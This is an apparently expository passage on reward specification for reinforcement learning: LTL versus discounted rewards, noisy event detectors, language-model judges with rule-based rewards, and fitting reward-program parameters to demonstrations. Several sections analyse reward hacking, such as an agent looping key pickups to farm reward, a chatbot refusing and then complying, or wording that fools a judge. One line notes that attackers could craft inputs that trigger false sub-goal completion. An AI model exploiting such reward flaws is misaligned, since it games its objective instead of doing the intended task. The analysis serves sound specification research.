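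The trap task distinguishes LTL from reward machines. Suppose an agent can stay in a safe state forever, but its policy enters a permanent trap with probability α at each step. If α is 0, the agent is certain to satisfy the formula G ¬trap. For any α above 0, the agent will eventually enter the trap, so the probability of satisfying the formula is 0. LTL therefore rates a policy with a one in 10,000 risk per step as no better than one that enters the trap immediately.

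Discounted rewards can't produce such a jump. If the agent receives 1 for each step in the safe state and γ is 0.99, its expected return is 100 with no risk of entering the trap, about 99 with a risk of one in 10,000 per step, and 1 if it enters the trap immediately. Subramani and colleagues prove that, under any reward machine in this environment, a small change in the policy causes only a small change in expected return.

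LTL is more expressive on this task, but many designers would prefer the discounted reward. A policy with a risk of one in 10,000 per step has about a 90% chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 steps, which may be longer than the robot will run. A designer who writes G ¬trap might not realise that avoiding the trap for 1,000 steps counts for nothing under the formula if the robot enters it later.

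One more general formalism assigns an arbitrary number to every complete trajectory and ranks policies by their average, which covers all three columns of the table. It still can't express indifference above a threshold, such as wanting a robot to follow a certain route on at least half its runs without caring how far above half it gets. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are too hard to optimise in general, and they recommend choosing a formalism for each task.

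### Why "eventually" has no finite-sample guarantee

Suppose DoorKey had no time limit. In one version, each attempt to unlock the door succeeds with probability one in a million. In another, every attempt fails. An agent that keeps trying satisfies "eventually unlock the door" with probability 1 in the first version and 0 in the second.

The agent needs a very large number of attempts to tell the two versions apart. After a million failures, it can't rule out the working lock, which would produce that many failures in a row about 37% of the time. It would need about three million attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the working lock open. If the probability of success were one in a billion, it would need about three billion. For any number of attempts the designer allows, there is a lock that opens too rarely for the agent to reliably tell the two versions apart.

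Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) formalize and prove this intuition in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. Adapted to DoorKey, their basic example gives the agent two identical-looking keys. On each attempt, the right key opens the lock with probability p, the wrong key jams it permanently with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. Always using the right key eventually opens the lock with probability 1, while always using the wrong one never does. The agent can only guess between the keys until it has seen the lock open or jam.

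After N attempts, the chance of having seen neither event is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong half the time. To keep the probability of learning the wrong policy below δ, the agent therefore needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) ÷ log(1 − p)

attempts. With δ = 0.1 and p equal to one in a million, this is about 1.6 million. As p approaches 0, the number grows without limit.

Yang and colleagues consider a guarantee called "probably approximately correct", which requires an algorithm to produce a nearly optimal policy with high probability. The number of samples it uses may depend on the size of the environment and the required accuracy, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They prove that an LTL formula allows this guarantee only if some fixed number of initial steps always settles whether a run satisfies the formula. "The door is open now and at the next step" meets this condition, but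 "eventually reach the goal" and "always avoid the trap" do not.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently prove that no algorithm has this guarantee for "eventually" and "always" objectives. Despite both results, agents can sometimes learn these objectives. Yang and colleagues found that several published algorithms did learn, but needed sharply more samples as p was reduced from 0.1 to 0.001. An engineer who doesn't know p can't tell whether training has gone on long enough.

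### Deadlines, discounts and what they change

The simplest fix is to add a deadline. "Reach the goal within 100 steps" allows a guarantee because the outcome is known after 100 steps, and MiniGrid's time limit already makes DoorKey this kind of task. In 100 attempts, the one-in-a-million lock opens with probability 0.0001, so an agent that can't distinguish it from a broken lock loses almost nothing. However, reaching the goal at step 101 now counts as failure.

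Discounting has a similar effect. If the agent receives 1 for opening the lock and γ is 0.99, trying the one-in-a-million lock forever has a value of about 0.0001, because success will probably come after discounting has reduced the reward to almost nothing. Algorithms with finite-sample guarantees exist for discounted rewards.

Discounting can reverse the designer's preference between speed and reliability. Suppose a quick route reaches the goal at the next step with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, while a certain route always reaches it after 100 steps. The objective "eventually reach the goal" favours the certain route. With a reward of 1 for arriving and γ = 0.99, however, the quick route is worth 0.89 and the certain one 0.37. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the certain route slightly better, at 0.905 to 0.899, but the order reverses again if that route takes 1,000 steps. Alur and colleagues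 prove that a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities cannot choose a discounted reward machine that avoids this problem in every environment. Their proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history.

Yang and colleagues also describe repairs that leave the formula alone.

| Repair | Why it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Set a deadline | A fixed number of steps settles success | Late success counts as failure |
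| Discount later rewards | Distant events have little effect on the return | A quick but unreliable route can beat a slow, certain one |
| Assume a minimum probability for every possible transition | Important events can't be arbitrarily rare | The guarantee fails if the assumption is wrong |
| Report how far the policy might be from the best | The user sees how uncertain the result is | The reported margin may be too wide to be useful |

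In the two-key example, a known minimum probability of one in 1,000 would reduce the lower bound from 1.6 million attempts to about 1,600.

Another option is to maximise the long-run average reward per step. If the agent receives 1 for every step after it first reaches the goal, the average approaches 1 however long it took to get there. Alur and colleagues show that this preserves the optimal policies for "eventually" and "always" objectives. It doesn't work as easily for G F, which requires something to keep recurring. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares a policy that is certain to make progress every tenth step with one that has a 50% chance of making progress at every step and a 50% chance of never making any. The first is better under the formula because it is certain to satisfy it. But if the agent receives 1 each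 time it makes progress, the second has the higher expected average, 0.5 compared with 0.1.

Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only event names can fix this for every environment. They left open whether a machine built around a particular environment's states could. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) addresses this problem by translating the objectives into average rewards, which preserves optimal policies and doesn't require the transition probabilities. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) applies average rewards to tasks that continue indefinitely. These translations can't provide the missing finite-sample guarantee, because Yang and colleagues' theorem applies to every reinforcement learning algorithm, whatever reward it uses internally.

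### A correct formula and a wrong reward

When designers write an objective in temporal logic and software converts it into a reward, the agent trains on a reward that the designers may never see. An early method used Rabin automata, which have one or more pairs of "bad" and "good" transitions. A Rabin automaton accepts an infinite run if, for at least one pair, the bad transitions eventually stop and the good ones recur for ever.

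According to Hahn and colleagues, Sadigh and co-workers turned each pair into its own reward function in 2014, one that penalizes bad transitions and rewards good ones. Sadigh's group claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, then for at least one pair, every optimal policy does so too, provided the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. Hahn and colleagues showed that this method can fail to find the best policy.

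A simple example, different from theirs, shows how. A robot must eventually park permanently in bay A or bay B, which in LTL is F G A ∨ F G B. It can take a conveyor, which delivers it to either bay with equal probability, or a ramp to a specific bay, which delivers it there with probability 0.6 and otherwise drops it into a pit. The robot can't leave a bay or the pit. The automaton has one pair for each bay. Suppose the reward for bay A is 1 for each step spent there and −10 for each step elsewhere, and the reward for bay B works the same way.

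| Choice | Probability of satisfying the formula | Long-run average, bay A reward | Long-run average, bay B reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conveyor | 1 | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Ramp to A | 0.6 | −3.4 | −10 |
| Ramp to B | 0.6 | −10 | −3.4 |

Under either reward, the best choice is a ramp, although only the conveyor always satisfies the formula. Changing the penalty doesn't help, because the ramp to A is more likely than the conveyor to reach bay A. The fault lies in choosing one pair in advance, when the formula allows a different pair to succeed on each run. Checking only the formula would not reveal this fault.

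Hahn and colleagues replaced the Rabin automaton with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a single set of good transitions and no bad ones. It also lets the agent guess during the run. In the parking example, the robot can wait until the conveyor has delivered it and then commit to the bay it is in. Each good transition after that ends the run in success with a small probability, and the agent maximises its chance of a successful ending. The conveyor now scores 1 and each ramp 0.6, as the formula requires.

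Later work supports the change. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) confirms that the direct translation from Rabin automata fails, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata because other types cause difficulties.

The repaired translation still requires someone to choose the chance of ending at each good transition. Its score approaches the true probability of satisfying the formula only as that chance approaches 0. If it is 1%, a robot that commits to a bay, stays for 500 steps and then leaves for good counts as a success 99% of the time, although it has violated the formula. Alur and colleagues observe that several published translations are correct for some value of such a parameter but give no way to compute that value. A reviewer who approves the formula therefore also needs to know which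 value the engineers used and how long the robot will run.

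## Connecting the symbols to what the agent senses

A rule such as "give 3 for unlocking the door" has no effect until the labelling function signals that the agent has unlocked the door. Designers can build this function in several ways.

| Labelling function | How it decides that the door is unlocked | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator code | It reads the door's state from the simulator's memory | It works only in a simulator, and may contain programming mistakes |
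| Hand-written threshold | It checks whether the door has swung open by more than 5 degrees | A loose door can move that far while locked |
| Neural detector | It classifies each camera image | Shadows, blocked views and unfamiliar doors cause errors |
| Language model as judge | It answers a written question about an image or a transcript | It can misread the question or accept a false statement |

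The reward function contains the same line in all four cases. That line can match the designer's intention exactly while the agent earns reward for something else.

### What one false alarm does

Suppose the detector for "pick up key" gives a false alarm on 1% of steps. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 300-step episode is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a rate of about one false alarm in 5,850 steps.

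In a weighted sum, a false pickup adds 2 to the return and has no further effect. In the DoorKey reward machine without a "drop key" row, it also moves the machine permanently from u₀ to u₁. A policy that has learned to head for the door in u₁ will walk to a locked door without the key. If the agent goes back and picks up the key, it earns nothing, because the machine has already given that reward.

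False alarms can also make the machine register the task as complete when it isn't. Suppose the detectors for picking up the key, unlocking the door and reaching the goal each have a 1% false-alarm rate per step. An agent that stands still for 300 steps will then move the machine to its end state and collect the full reward of 15 in about 58% of episodes.

Even an accurate detector can produce many false detections when most steps contain no event. Parac and colleagues give the example of a robot looking for coffee in an office of 108 grid cells, two of which have coffee machines. Its sensor fires in 99% of visits to cells with coffee machines and 1% of visits to other cells. If the robot visits every cell 100 times, the sensor will fire 198 times at coffee machines and 106 times elsewhere, so a detection is correct only 65% of the time. By the same arithmetic, an equally accurate sensor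 for the single office cell would be wrong slightly more often than right when it fired.

### Estimating the machine's state

An agent with unreliable detectors can try to estimate the reward machine's true state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to do this. The agents received correct rewards during training but had to act without knowing the true state.

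In one task, a robot must dig up gold and carry it to a depot, using a detector that can confuse gold with iron pyrite. The simplest method treats an event as real whenever the detector gives it a probability of at least 50%. With this method, the robot dug in a nearby cell that the detector rated 60% likely to hold gold, dug up pyrite, and went straight to the depot.

Another method keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it at every step, as if each reading were independent evidence. If a cell is rated 30% likely to hold gold, the estimated chance of having gold is 30% after one dig, 1 − 0.7² = 51% after two, and 97% after ten. But the cell either has gold or doesn't, so further digging shouldn't change the estimate. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in the same place.

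The third method estimates the machine state directly from the whole history, so it can account for repeated readings that share the same error. For the gold task, the researchers used a simple rule that updates the estimate only on the first dig in each cell. For the larger tasks, they trained a neural network to make the estimate. The table shows how agents using each method behaved in the gold task and two others.

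| Task | 50% threshold | Step-by-step probabilities | Estimate from the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring gold to the depot | Digs up pyrite and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same places | Digs in several different cells |
| Fetch a package without running a red light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Make sure three kitchen chores are done, then leave | Enters and does the chores | Wanders about outside the kitchen | Enters and does the chores |

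The car in the second task has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light while reversing. Because the light is red less than half the time, the threshold method never detects a violation. In the kitchen task, each chore has a one in three chance of being done already. The step-by-step method applies that chance again at every step, so after ten steps outside, its estimate of the probability that each chore is done reaches 98%.

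The whole-history method performed about as well as an agent with perfect labels in all the environments, including a fourth in which a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. However, in the three larger environments it relied on a neural network first trained on 2,000 episodes labelled with the true events and machine states. Such a network works for only one reward machine, so a designer who changes the machine's states may have to train a new network. This weakens one advantage of a readable reward, that people can correct it by editing a line.

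Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, as a detector in the traffic task. They showed it pictures of the grid and asked for the colour of the cell containing the car. On recorded runs, it was nearly as effective as a detector trained for the task.

### Learning a reward machine from unreliable events

Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, learns the machine itself from noisy detections. It takes runs in which each possible event has a probability and samples ten plausible event sequences from each run. It then searches for a machine that explains these sequences, with penalties for complexity and for each sequence left unexplained. The method can therefore ignore a rare sequence that looks like a sensor error. It assumes that the learner always knows whether a run ended in success or failure.

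The experiments covered errands in an office grid and a continuous world where the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. Depending on the noise setting, a detection had a 100%, 90% or 80% chance of being genuine. With two coffee machines in 108 cells, even the 80% level corresponds to a sensor that is right about 99.5% of the time at each step. In the main experiments, only the sensors for the first events the agent needed were noisy.

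Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with a correct hand-written machine on most tasks. An earlier method that accepted every detection as true did well on most tasks without noise, but much worse with it. Longer tasks were harder for Prob-IRM. At the 80% level, agents did well when they had to visit up to three places in order, began to struggle with four, and did very badly with five. If each of five labels has an 80% chance of being right, all five are right only 33% of the time, so the learner gets few clean examples of success.

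In one test, Parac and colleagues had agents take coffee to the office with every relevant sensor made noisy. Agents with the learned machine did better than agents with the correct hand-written one. In the hand-written machine, small probabilities of false detections built up until they sometimes ended the run early. They built up more slowly in the learned machine. This helps training but can make the machine harder to understand, because some parts may compensate for the sensors and have nothing to do with the task.

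They also replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. They measured each classifier's F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The average was 0.95 for mail but only 0.59 for the cells the agent had to avoid. With these classifiers, agents failed to reach the best performance whether the machine was learned or written by hand.

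### Learning detectors from labelled examples

In *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, Li and colleagues train an agent without giving it ground-truth rewards. They first train a detector for each symbol on labelled trajectories. A person then writes a reward machine using those symbols, and the agent calculates its own rewards from the detectors' outputs, so any detector error becomes part of the objective.

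The gridworld detectors learned from 5,000 random trajectories of 100 steps each. For a simulated robot arm with drawers and boxes, the researchers steered the arm by hand to record 350 trajectories. They compared the method with a neural reward model that learned from the same data to predict the reward for each complete task. The table gives average returns over five training runs, scored with the correct labels.

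| Task | Highest possible | Separate detectors and a reward machine | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Repeat that sequence as often as possible | Unknown | 5.36 | 0 |
| Visit all six objects in a set colour order | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Visit three colours in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Lift the red box and hold it | Unknown | 1,538 | 0 |
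| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

On the robot tasks, the neural reward model gave its agent high rewards for behaviour that earned almost nothing under the correct labels. It had little to learn from because few or none of the recorded trajectories completed the harder tasks. The separate detectors needed only examples of each symbol, such as "red box lifted", because the reward machine already defined how the symbols determined the reward.

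This is good evidence for learning symbols separately, but the detection tasks were easy. The gridworld "image" is an 8×8 array that identifies the colour and shape of the object in each cell, and the robot receives 78 numbers describing positions. Hand-written code also supplied the training labels, although, according to the paper, people could provide them instead. A robot with a camera in a cluttered room would probably need far more examples.

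This approach keeps much of the readability. People chose the names before training, so a reader knows what "red box lifted" is supposed to mean and can test the detector on new examples. But the formal language can't guarantee that the detector is right. Li and colleagues warn that if the detector assigns the wrong symbols to some states, the specification no longer matches what people intended. They add that an attacker could create inputs that make an agent register a sub-goal as complete.

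### Symbols without names

Other methods learn the symbols without labels. Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, train a network to sort observations into a fixed number of anonymous symbols. They also learn probability tables for how each symbol changes the machine's state and what reward each state gives. Training adjusts the network and the tables together until the predicted rewards match the ones the agent received. As a temperature setting approaches zero, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the learned machine behaves like an ordinary automaton.

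The experiments tested the method on navigation tasks, with either coordinates or 64×64-pixel images as input. It generally earned more reward than agents with recurrent networks, which store a summary of the past as a list of numbers. The advantage was largest when the task included things to avoid. The method was given the correct number of symbols, five, which a designer often wouldn't know.

The paper describes the result as far more explainable than ordinary deep reinforcement learning because automata are finite and compact, but its experiments measure only reward. Agents performed almost equally well with 5 machine states and with 30. With five symbols, that means reading 25 transitions or 150, but performance alone gives a designer little reason to choose the smaller machine. The method also learns from existing rewards, so it can help describe an objective but can't replace specifying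 one.

A reader also has to work out what "symbol 3" means. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, show that this problem remains even when learning succeeds completely. Their method infers both the symbols and the machine's transitions from an expert's behaviour in a 4×4 grid, given exact knowledge of how the expert acts after each possible history. In a task of patrolling four rooms, it found 36 solutions, which all grouped the cells correctly and differed only in how they numbered the symbols and machine states.

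With 16 cells, a person can see which ones share a symbol and name that symbol "room A". With camera images, they would have to look through many examples of each symbol and guess what the examples have in common. If every unlocked door they saw was also open, they might name a symbol "door unlocked" when the network had learned to detect open doors.

### Language models as judges

Developers train chatbots on goals that no simulator can check, such as refusing a dangerous request without lecturing the user. Reward models for such goals usually learn from human ratings, which can include the raters' mistakes. In one experiment by OpenAI researchers, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would be useless to people in other countries.

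Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, instead break the desired behaviour into simple propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "uses judgmental language". A language model judges whether each one is true of a reply. The probability it gives to answering "yes" becomes a feature in a weighted sum, which the researchers add to the score from an ordinary reward model:

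total reward = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here φ₁ (phi) is the first feature. The table uses made-up weights and probabilities to show how this could work for a request the chatbot should refuse.

| Proposition | Weight | Polite refusal | Harmful answer | Refusal followed by harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 2 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Apologises briefly | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
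| Is judgmental | −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Complies with the request | −4 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| **Total from the rules** | | **2.28** | **−3.84** | **1.15** |

The rules rank the polite refusal first, but the reward model can overturn that ranking. It's a neural network trained to favour helpful replies, so it might score the last reply, which refuses and then answers anyway, well above the polite refusal. If the difference is more than 1.13, the chatbot earns more for the last reply. The judge made this easier by giving compliance a probability of only 0.30. A reader who saw only the propositions and weights would miss both problems.

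The actual system used between 18 and 23 features, depending on whether the chatbot should refuse briefly, refuse with sympathy or comply. Some features combined several propositions into a grade such as "ideal" by multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the products. As with the robot digging for gold, multiplying can give a misleading grade if the judge makes several errors because of one misunderstanding.

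Mu and colleagues checked their judges against 518 hand-labelled replies. Average accuracy was 44% for the smallest model, which is worse than guessing on yes-or-no questions, and 68%, 75% and 94% for larger ones. The researchers had also used these replies to refine the judge's instructions, so accuracy on new replies may be lower. However, current models are much more capable than those of 2024.

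The trained chatbot scored 97.1 on a measure combining safety and usefulness. A version trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, and one trained with human safety ratings scored 91.7, largely because it refused too many harmless requests. These results support the complete system, including its neural reward model, but they don't measure how well people could predict the chatbot's behaviour from the rules.

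Since 2025, developers have extended this approach with rubrics, which are checklists that can differ for every prompt. A judge marks each item, and the score is commonly the points earned divided by the points available. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising an emergency call and 3 for explaining the likely causes. A reply that explains the causes but only says "seek help if you are worried" should score 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. If the judge accepts that phrase as advice to make an emergency call, the score becomes 1.

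Longer rubrics show more clearly what each reply earned points for, but they give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge is 94% accurate on each item and its errors are independent, it will mark all 20 items on a checklist correctly only 29% of the time. Random errors tend to average out over many replies. Consistent errors are more serious because the chatbot can learn to produce the wording that triggers them. Developers therefore need to recheck the judge on replies from the trained chatbot, where it may be less accurate than it was on earlier replies.

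## Writing the structure by hand and fitting the numbers to demonstrations

Even with perfect detectors, a designer would have to decide how much each event is worth. Zhou and Li argue that people can provide the structure of a reward but find it hard to choose the amounts, so their method leaves the amounts blank and fits them to demonstrations.

### The sketch, the holes and the constraint

Zhou and Li call the unfinished program a sketch and each blank a hole. The DoorKey sketch has five holes: ?₁ for reaching the goal, ?₂ for unlocking the door, ?₃ for closing it, ?₄ for picking up the key and ?₅ for dropping it.

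The designer also writes a symbolic constraint, which is a set of conditions that the numbers must satisfy. The DoorKey constraint has five conditions.

| Condition | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| No hole exceeds ?₁ | Reward reaching the goal |
| ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0 | Penalise dropping an unused key |
| No hole except ?₁ exceeds ?₂ | Reward unlocking the door |
| ?₃ ≤ 0 | Penalise closing the door |
| ?₃ + ?₂ ≤ 0 | Keep that penalty mild |

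The last condition is meant to set a maximum penalty, but it sets a minimum instead. If unlocking the door earns 0.5, the condition requires ?₃ to be −0.5 or lower. The sketch also limits the total penalty, so any penalty above 0.5 would exceed that limit the first time the agent closes the door, and the program would never deduct it. The mistake may be confined to the printed table, since replacing ≤ with ≥ would give the intended meaning. A reader can find it by trying a few numbers, but has to check the condition against both its description and the program.

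Any set of numbers that satisfies the constraint completes the sketch. Zhou and Li warn that the result may still be an ineffective reward.

### The key loop

Suppose the completed program gives 0.5 for picking up the key, −0.3 for dropping it, 0.5 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, an agent that picks up and drops the key forever has a return of

(0.5 − 0.99 × 0.3) × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.203 ÷ 0.0199 ≈ 10.2

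An agent that completes the task without looping earns at most 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2, even before discounting. The looping agent passes that total after 11 rounds, or 22 steps.

These numbers satisfy the condition that reaching the goal earns the most, because no other event is worth more than 1. But that condition compares only single rewards, and the agent can accumulate reward by repeating the loop. The condition ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0 does rule out these numbers, since 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

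As before, a larger penalty removes the loop. At 0.6, the sum is −0.1, and looping forever has a return of about −4.7.

The condition ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0 works only if the program applies both numbers in the same circumstances. Once the agent has unlocked the door, the sketch no longer penalises it for dropping the key. If picking up the key still earned 0.5, the agent could repeatedly drop it without penalty and pick it up again for a return of about 25, even though the numbers satisfy the condition. Zhou and Li's sketch checks whether the door has already been unlocked for both pickups and drops, which prevents this loop as long as later pickups also earn 0. Potential-based shaping prevents such loops in general, whereas a designer who relies on constraints has to think of each one.

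### Fitting the numbers

Zhou and Li describe two problems with choosing the numbers without demonstrations. Sparse rewards rarely give the agent feedback, and rewards for intermediate stages may teach it to pursue the wrong stages. For example, suppose a direct attempt at a task succeeds 5% of the time. The agent can instead try for an intermediate stage, which it reaches 50% of the time, but from there it finishes the task only 1% of the time, for an overall success rate of 0.5%. The direct attempt is ten times as likely to succeed, yet a reward for reaching the intermediate stage could keep the agent on the worse route for much of its training.

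The algorithm instead looks for numbers under which a high-scoring agent would behave like the demonstrator. It treats each completed program l as defining a probability for every trajectory τ (tau):

p(τ | l) = p(τ) × exp(l(τ)) ÷ Z

Here l(τ) is the total reward that the program gives the trajectory, p(τ) reflects how likely the environment makes it, and Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If two trajectories have the same p(τ) and one earns 1 more reward than the other, the higher-reward trajectory is e (about 2.7) times as likely. Ideally, these probabilities would match how often each trajectory appears in the demonstrations. A given sketch may have no numbers that make them match exactly, so the algorithm looks for a good approximation.

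It trains three neural networks together. The policy controls the agent. The sampler proposes numbers for the holes by giving a mean and a variance for each. The discriminator tries to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy produces a batch of trajectories.
2. The sampler's most likely numbers, which are its means, complete the sketch. The policy trains on the rewards from this program.
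3. The sampler draws 16 other sets of numbers, and each resulting program scores the same trajectories.
4. The discriminator trains to distinguish the expert's trajectories from the agent's.
5. The sampler adjusts its means and variances to favour programs that make the discriminator's task harder and satisfy the constraint.

The discriminator gives each step a score f. If the program gives that step a reward r, the estimated probability that the step came from the expert is

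D = exp(f) ÷ (exp(f) + exp(r))

With f = 1 and r = 0, for example, D is about 0.73. The product of D over all the steps is the probability that the discriminator labels the whole trajectory "expert", and the product of 1 − D is the probability that it labels the trajectory "agent".

The sampler improves when the discriminator makes mistakes. The main part of its objective is

J_gen = E[log P("expert" | agent's trajectory)] + E[log P("agent" | expert's trajectory)]

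where E means an average over trajectories and over the programs that the sampler proposes. The part about the agent's trajectories favours programs whose high-scoring behaviour looks like the expert's. The part about the expert's trajectories favours programs that give the expert's steps high rewards, because a higher r makes D smaller.

The first average should use trajectories that the candidate program rewards highly. Training a new agent for every candidate would be slow, so the algorithm uses importance sampling. It reuses the current policy's trajectories and weights each trajectory τ by exp(l(τ)) divided by its probability under the policy, where l(τ) is the total reward the candidate gives τ. If the policy is equally likely to produce two trajectories, and a candidate gives them total rewards of 2 and 0, their normalized weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

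The sampler's complete objective is

J = J_gen + J_c + H

The term J_c penalises numbers that violate the constraint. H is the entropy of the sampler's proposals. It is higher when the proposals are more varied, so including it discourages the sampler from settling on one set of numbers too early. The algorithm needs a sampler because the program contains "if" statements, which can make the reward jump when a number changes slightly. Ordinary gradient methods therefore can't adjust the numbers directly.

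In training, Zhou and Li multiply the effect of J_c by 100 million, but they apply it only to the sampler's means. J_c is also a penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that the final numbers satisfy the constraint. An engineer should check them afterwards, which is easy because there are only five.

The fitted numbers are also harder to interpret because the policy trains on a slightly different reward from the one the algorithm compared with the demonstrations. The algorithm treats exp(l(τ)) as a probability, so it tends to make total rewards negative even for good behaviour. To correct for this, Zhou and Li learn a constant that adjusts the reward at every step during fitting, then leave it out when they train the policy. Leaving it out preserves the ranking of trajectories of equal length, but it changes how much a quick finish is worth, because DoorKey ends when the agent reaches the green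 tile.

### Results in the mazes

The experiments used DoorKey and two harder MiniGrid tasks. In KeyCorridor, the agent searches several rooms for a key, unlocks another room, drops the key and picks up a ball. ObstructedMaze is harder still, with boxes and balls that block the agent's way. Zhou and Li fitted each sketch in a small maze with 10 demonstrations, then used the completed program to train new agents in larger mazes.

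| Task | Maze used for fitting | Effect of fewer demonstrations | Larger mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 8×8 grid | One worked as well as 10 | 16×16 grid |
| KeyCorridor | The smallest version | One worked as well as 10 | 10×10 and 16×16 grids |
| ObstructedMaze | Two rooms | Six worked about as well as 10, but fewer did much worse | Up to nine rooms |

In all three tasks, agents learned faster with the fitted reward than with the default reward, in both the small and the large mazes. The comparisons used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and AGAC, which also encourages exploration. In DoorKey, agents trained with three other methods earned almost no reward. Two of these methods, GAIL and GAN-GCL, learned from the same demonstrations using neural networks, and the third, RIDE, gave the agent a bonus for exploring. GAIL and GAN-GCL also failed in KeyCorridor.

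Zhou and Li measured success with the default reward. This was a good choice because an agent that spent the whole episode picking up and dropping the key would have scored 0, no matter how much reward the program gave it.

The comparison with GAIL and GAN-GCL shows less about the fitting algorithm, because those methods had to learn from the demonstrations that keys and doors matter, whereas a person had already written this into the sketch. In ObstructedMaze, Zhou and Li also reduced the PPO agents' rewards for revisiting situations within an episode, so the program was not the only thing guiding the agents.

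### Random numbers that satisfy the constraint

Zhou and Li tested how much the fitted numbers contribute by keeping each sketch and filling its holes with random numbers that satisfied the constraint. They tried three random sets for each task in a larger maze.

| Task | Random numbers | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Faster than the default reward | Fastest |
| KeyCorridor | Slower than the default reward | Fastest |
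| ObstructedMaze | Competitive at first, but performance later declined | No such decline |

The KeyCorridor result matters most for checking a reward by reading it. The random programs had the same structure as the fitted one and met every condition the designers had written down, yet they made training slower than a reward given only at the end of the task. Three random sets of numbers are too few to estimate how common bad ones are, but they show that meeting the written conditions doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

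A reader who compared a random program with the fitted one would see the same code with different numbers. The constraint would help them rule out the key loop, but they still couldn't tell which program would train an agent well, because that depends partly on what a half-trained agent tries, which the program doesn't describe.

The constraint helped the fitting algorithm. Without it, agents in the small DoorKey maze learned more slowly, at about the same speed as with the default reward. In KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li tried a weaker constraint that specified only whether each number should be positive or negative. For instance, it required a penalty for dropping an unused key, but didn't require the penalty to be large enough to cancel the reward for picking the key up. Agents still learned faster than with the default reward, but training was less stable than with the full constraint.

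### What the person wrote and what the algorithm learned

In Zhou and Li's method, a person chooses the events, supplies the code that detects them, and writes the program's branches and the constraint. The algorithm learns 5 numbers for DoorKey, 8 for KeyCorridor and 12 for ObstructedMaze. The finished program is readable mainly because a person wrote nearly all of it, and Zhou and Li didn't test whether other people could understand it.

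This division of work makes the method easier to inspect than a neural reward model, but it limits what demonstrations can correct. Suppose the DoorKey door is a fire door and the expert closes it in every demonstration. The condition ?₃ ≤ 0 prevents the algorithm from learning a positive reward for closing it, no matter how many demonstrations it receives.

Deleting that condition would create another problem, because the sketch limits the total penalty for closing the door but not the total reward. If ?₃ were positive, the agent could keep earning it by opening and closing the door repeatedly. The designer would have to rewrite that branch, for example by giving the reward only once.

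Demonstrations also provide little information about mistakes that experts don't make. If an expert never drops the key, the algorithm has to infer the penalty for dropping it by comparing the expert's trajectories with those of an agent that does. As Zhou and Li note, infinitely many reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour. The condition ?₄ + ?₅ ≤ 0 supplies information that good demonstrations may lack.

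### Reward machines with counters and holes

Zhou and Li (2022), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine*, apply the same idea to automata. An ordinary reward machine responds to current events and pays fixed amounts. A symbolic reward machine can also check conditions on the whole history and calculate its payments from formulas with holes. Each transition has the form

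q —ψ // r→ q′

which means that if the machine is in state q and the history satisfies condition ψ (psi), it pays r and moves to q′.

Counters can keep the machine small. An ordinary reward machine would need extra states to count how often the agent had closed the door, but Zhou and Li's symbolic machine for DoorKey uses a counter and has only two working states, one before the agent unlocks the door and one after. However, a reader can no longer find every loop with a positive total reward by following the arrows and adding up fixed rewards, because the rewards may change as the counters increase. The DoorKey constraint in this paper also repeats the condition whose inequality seems to be reversed.

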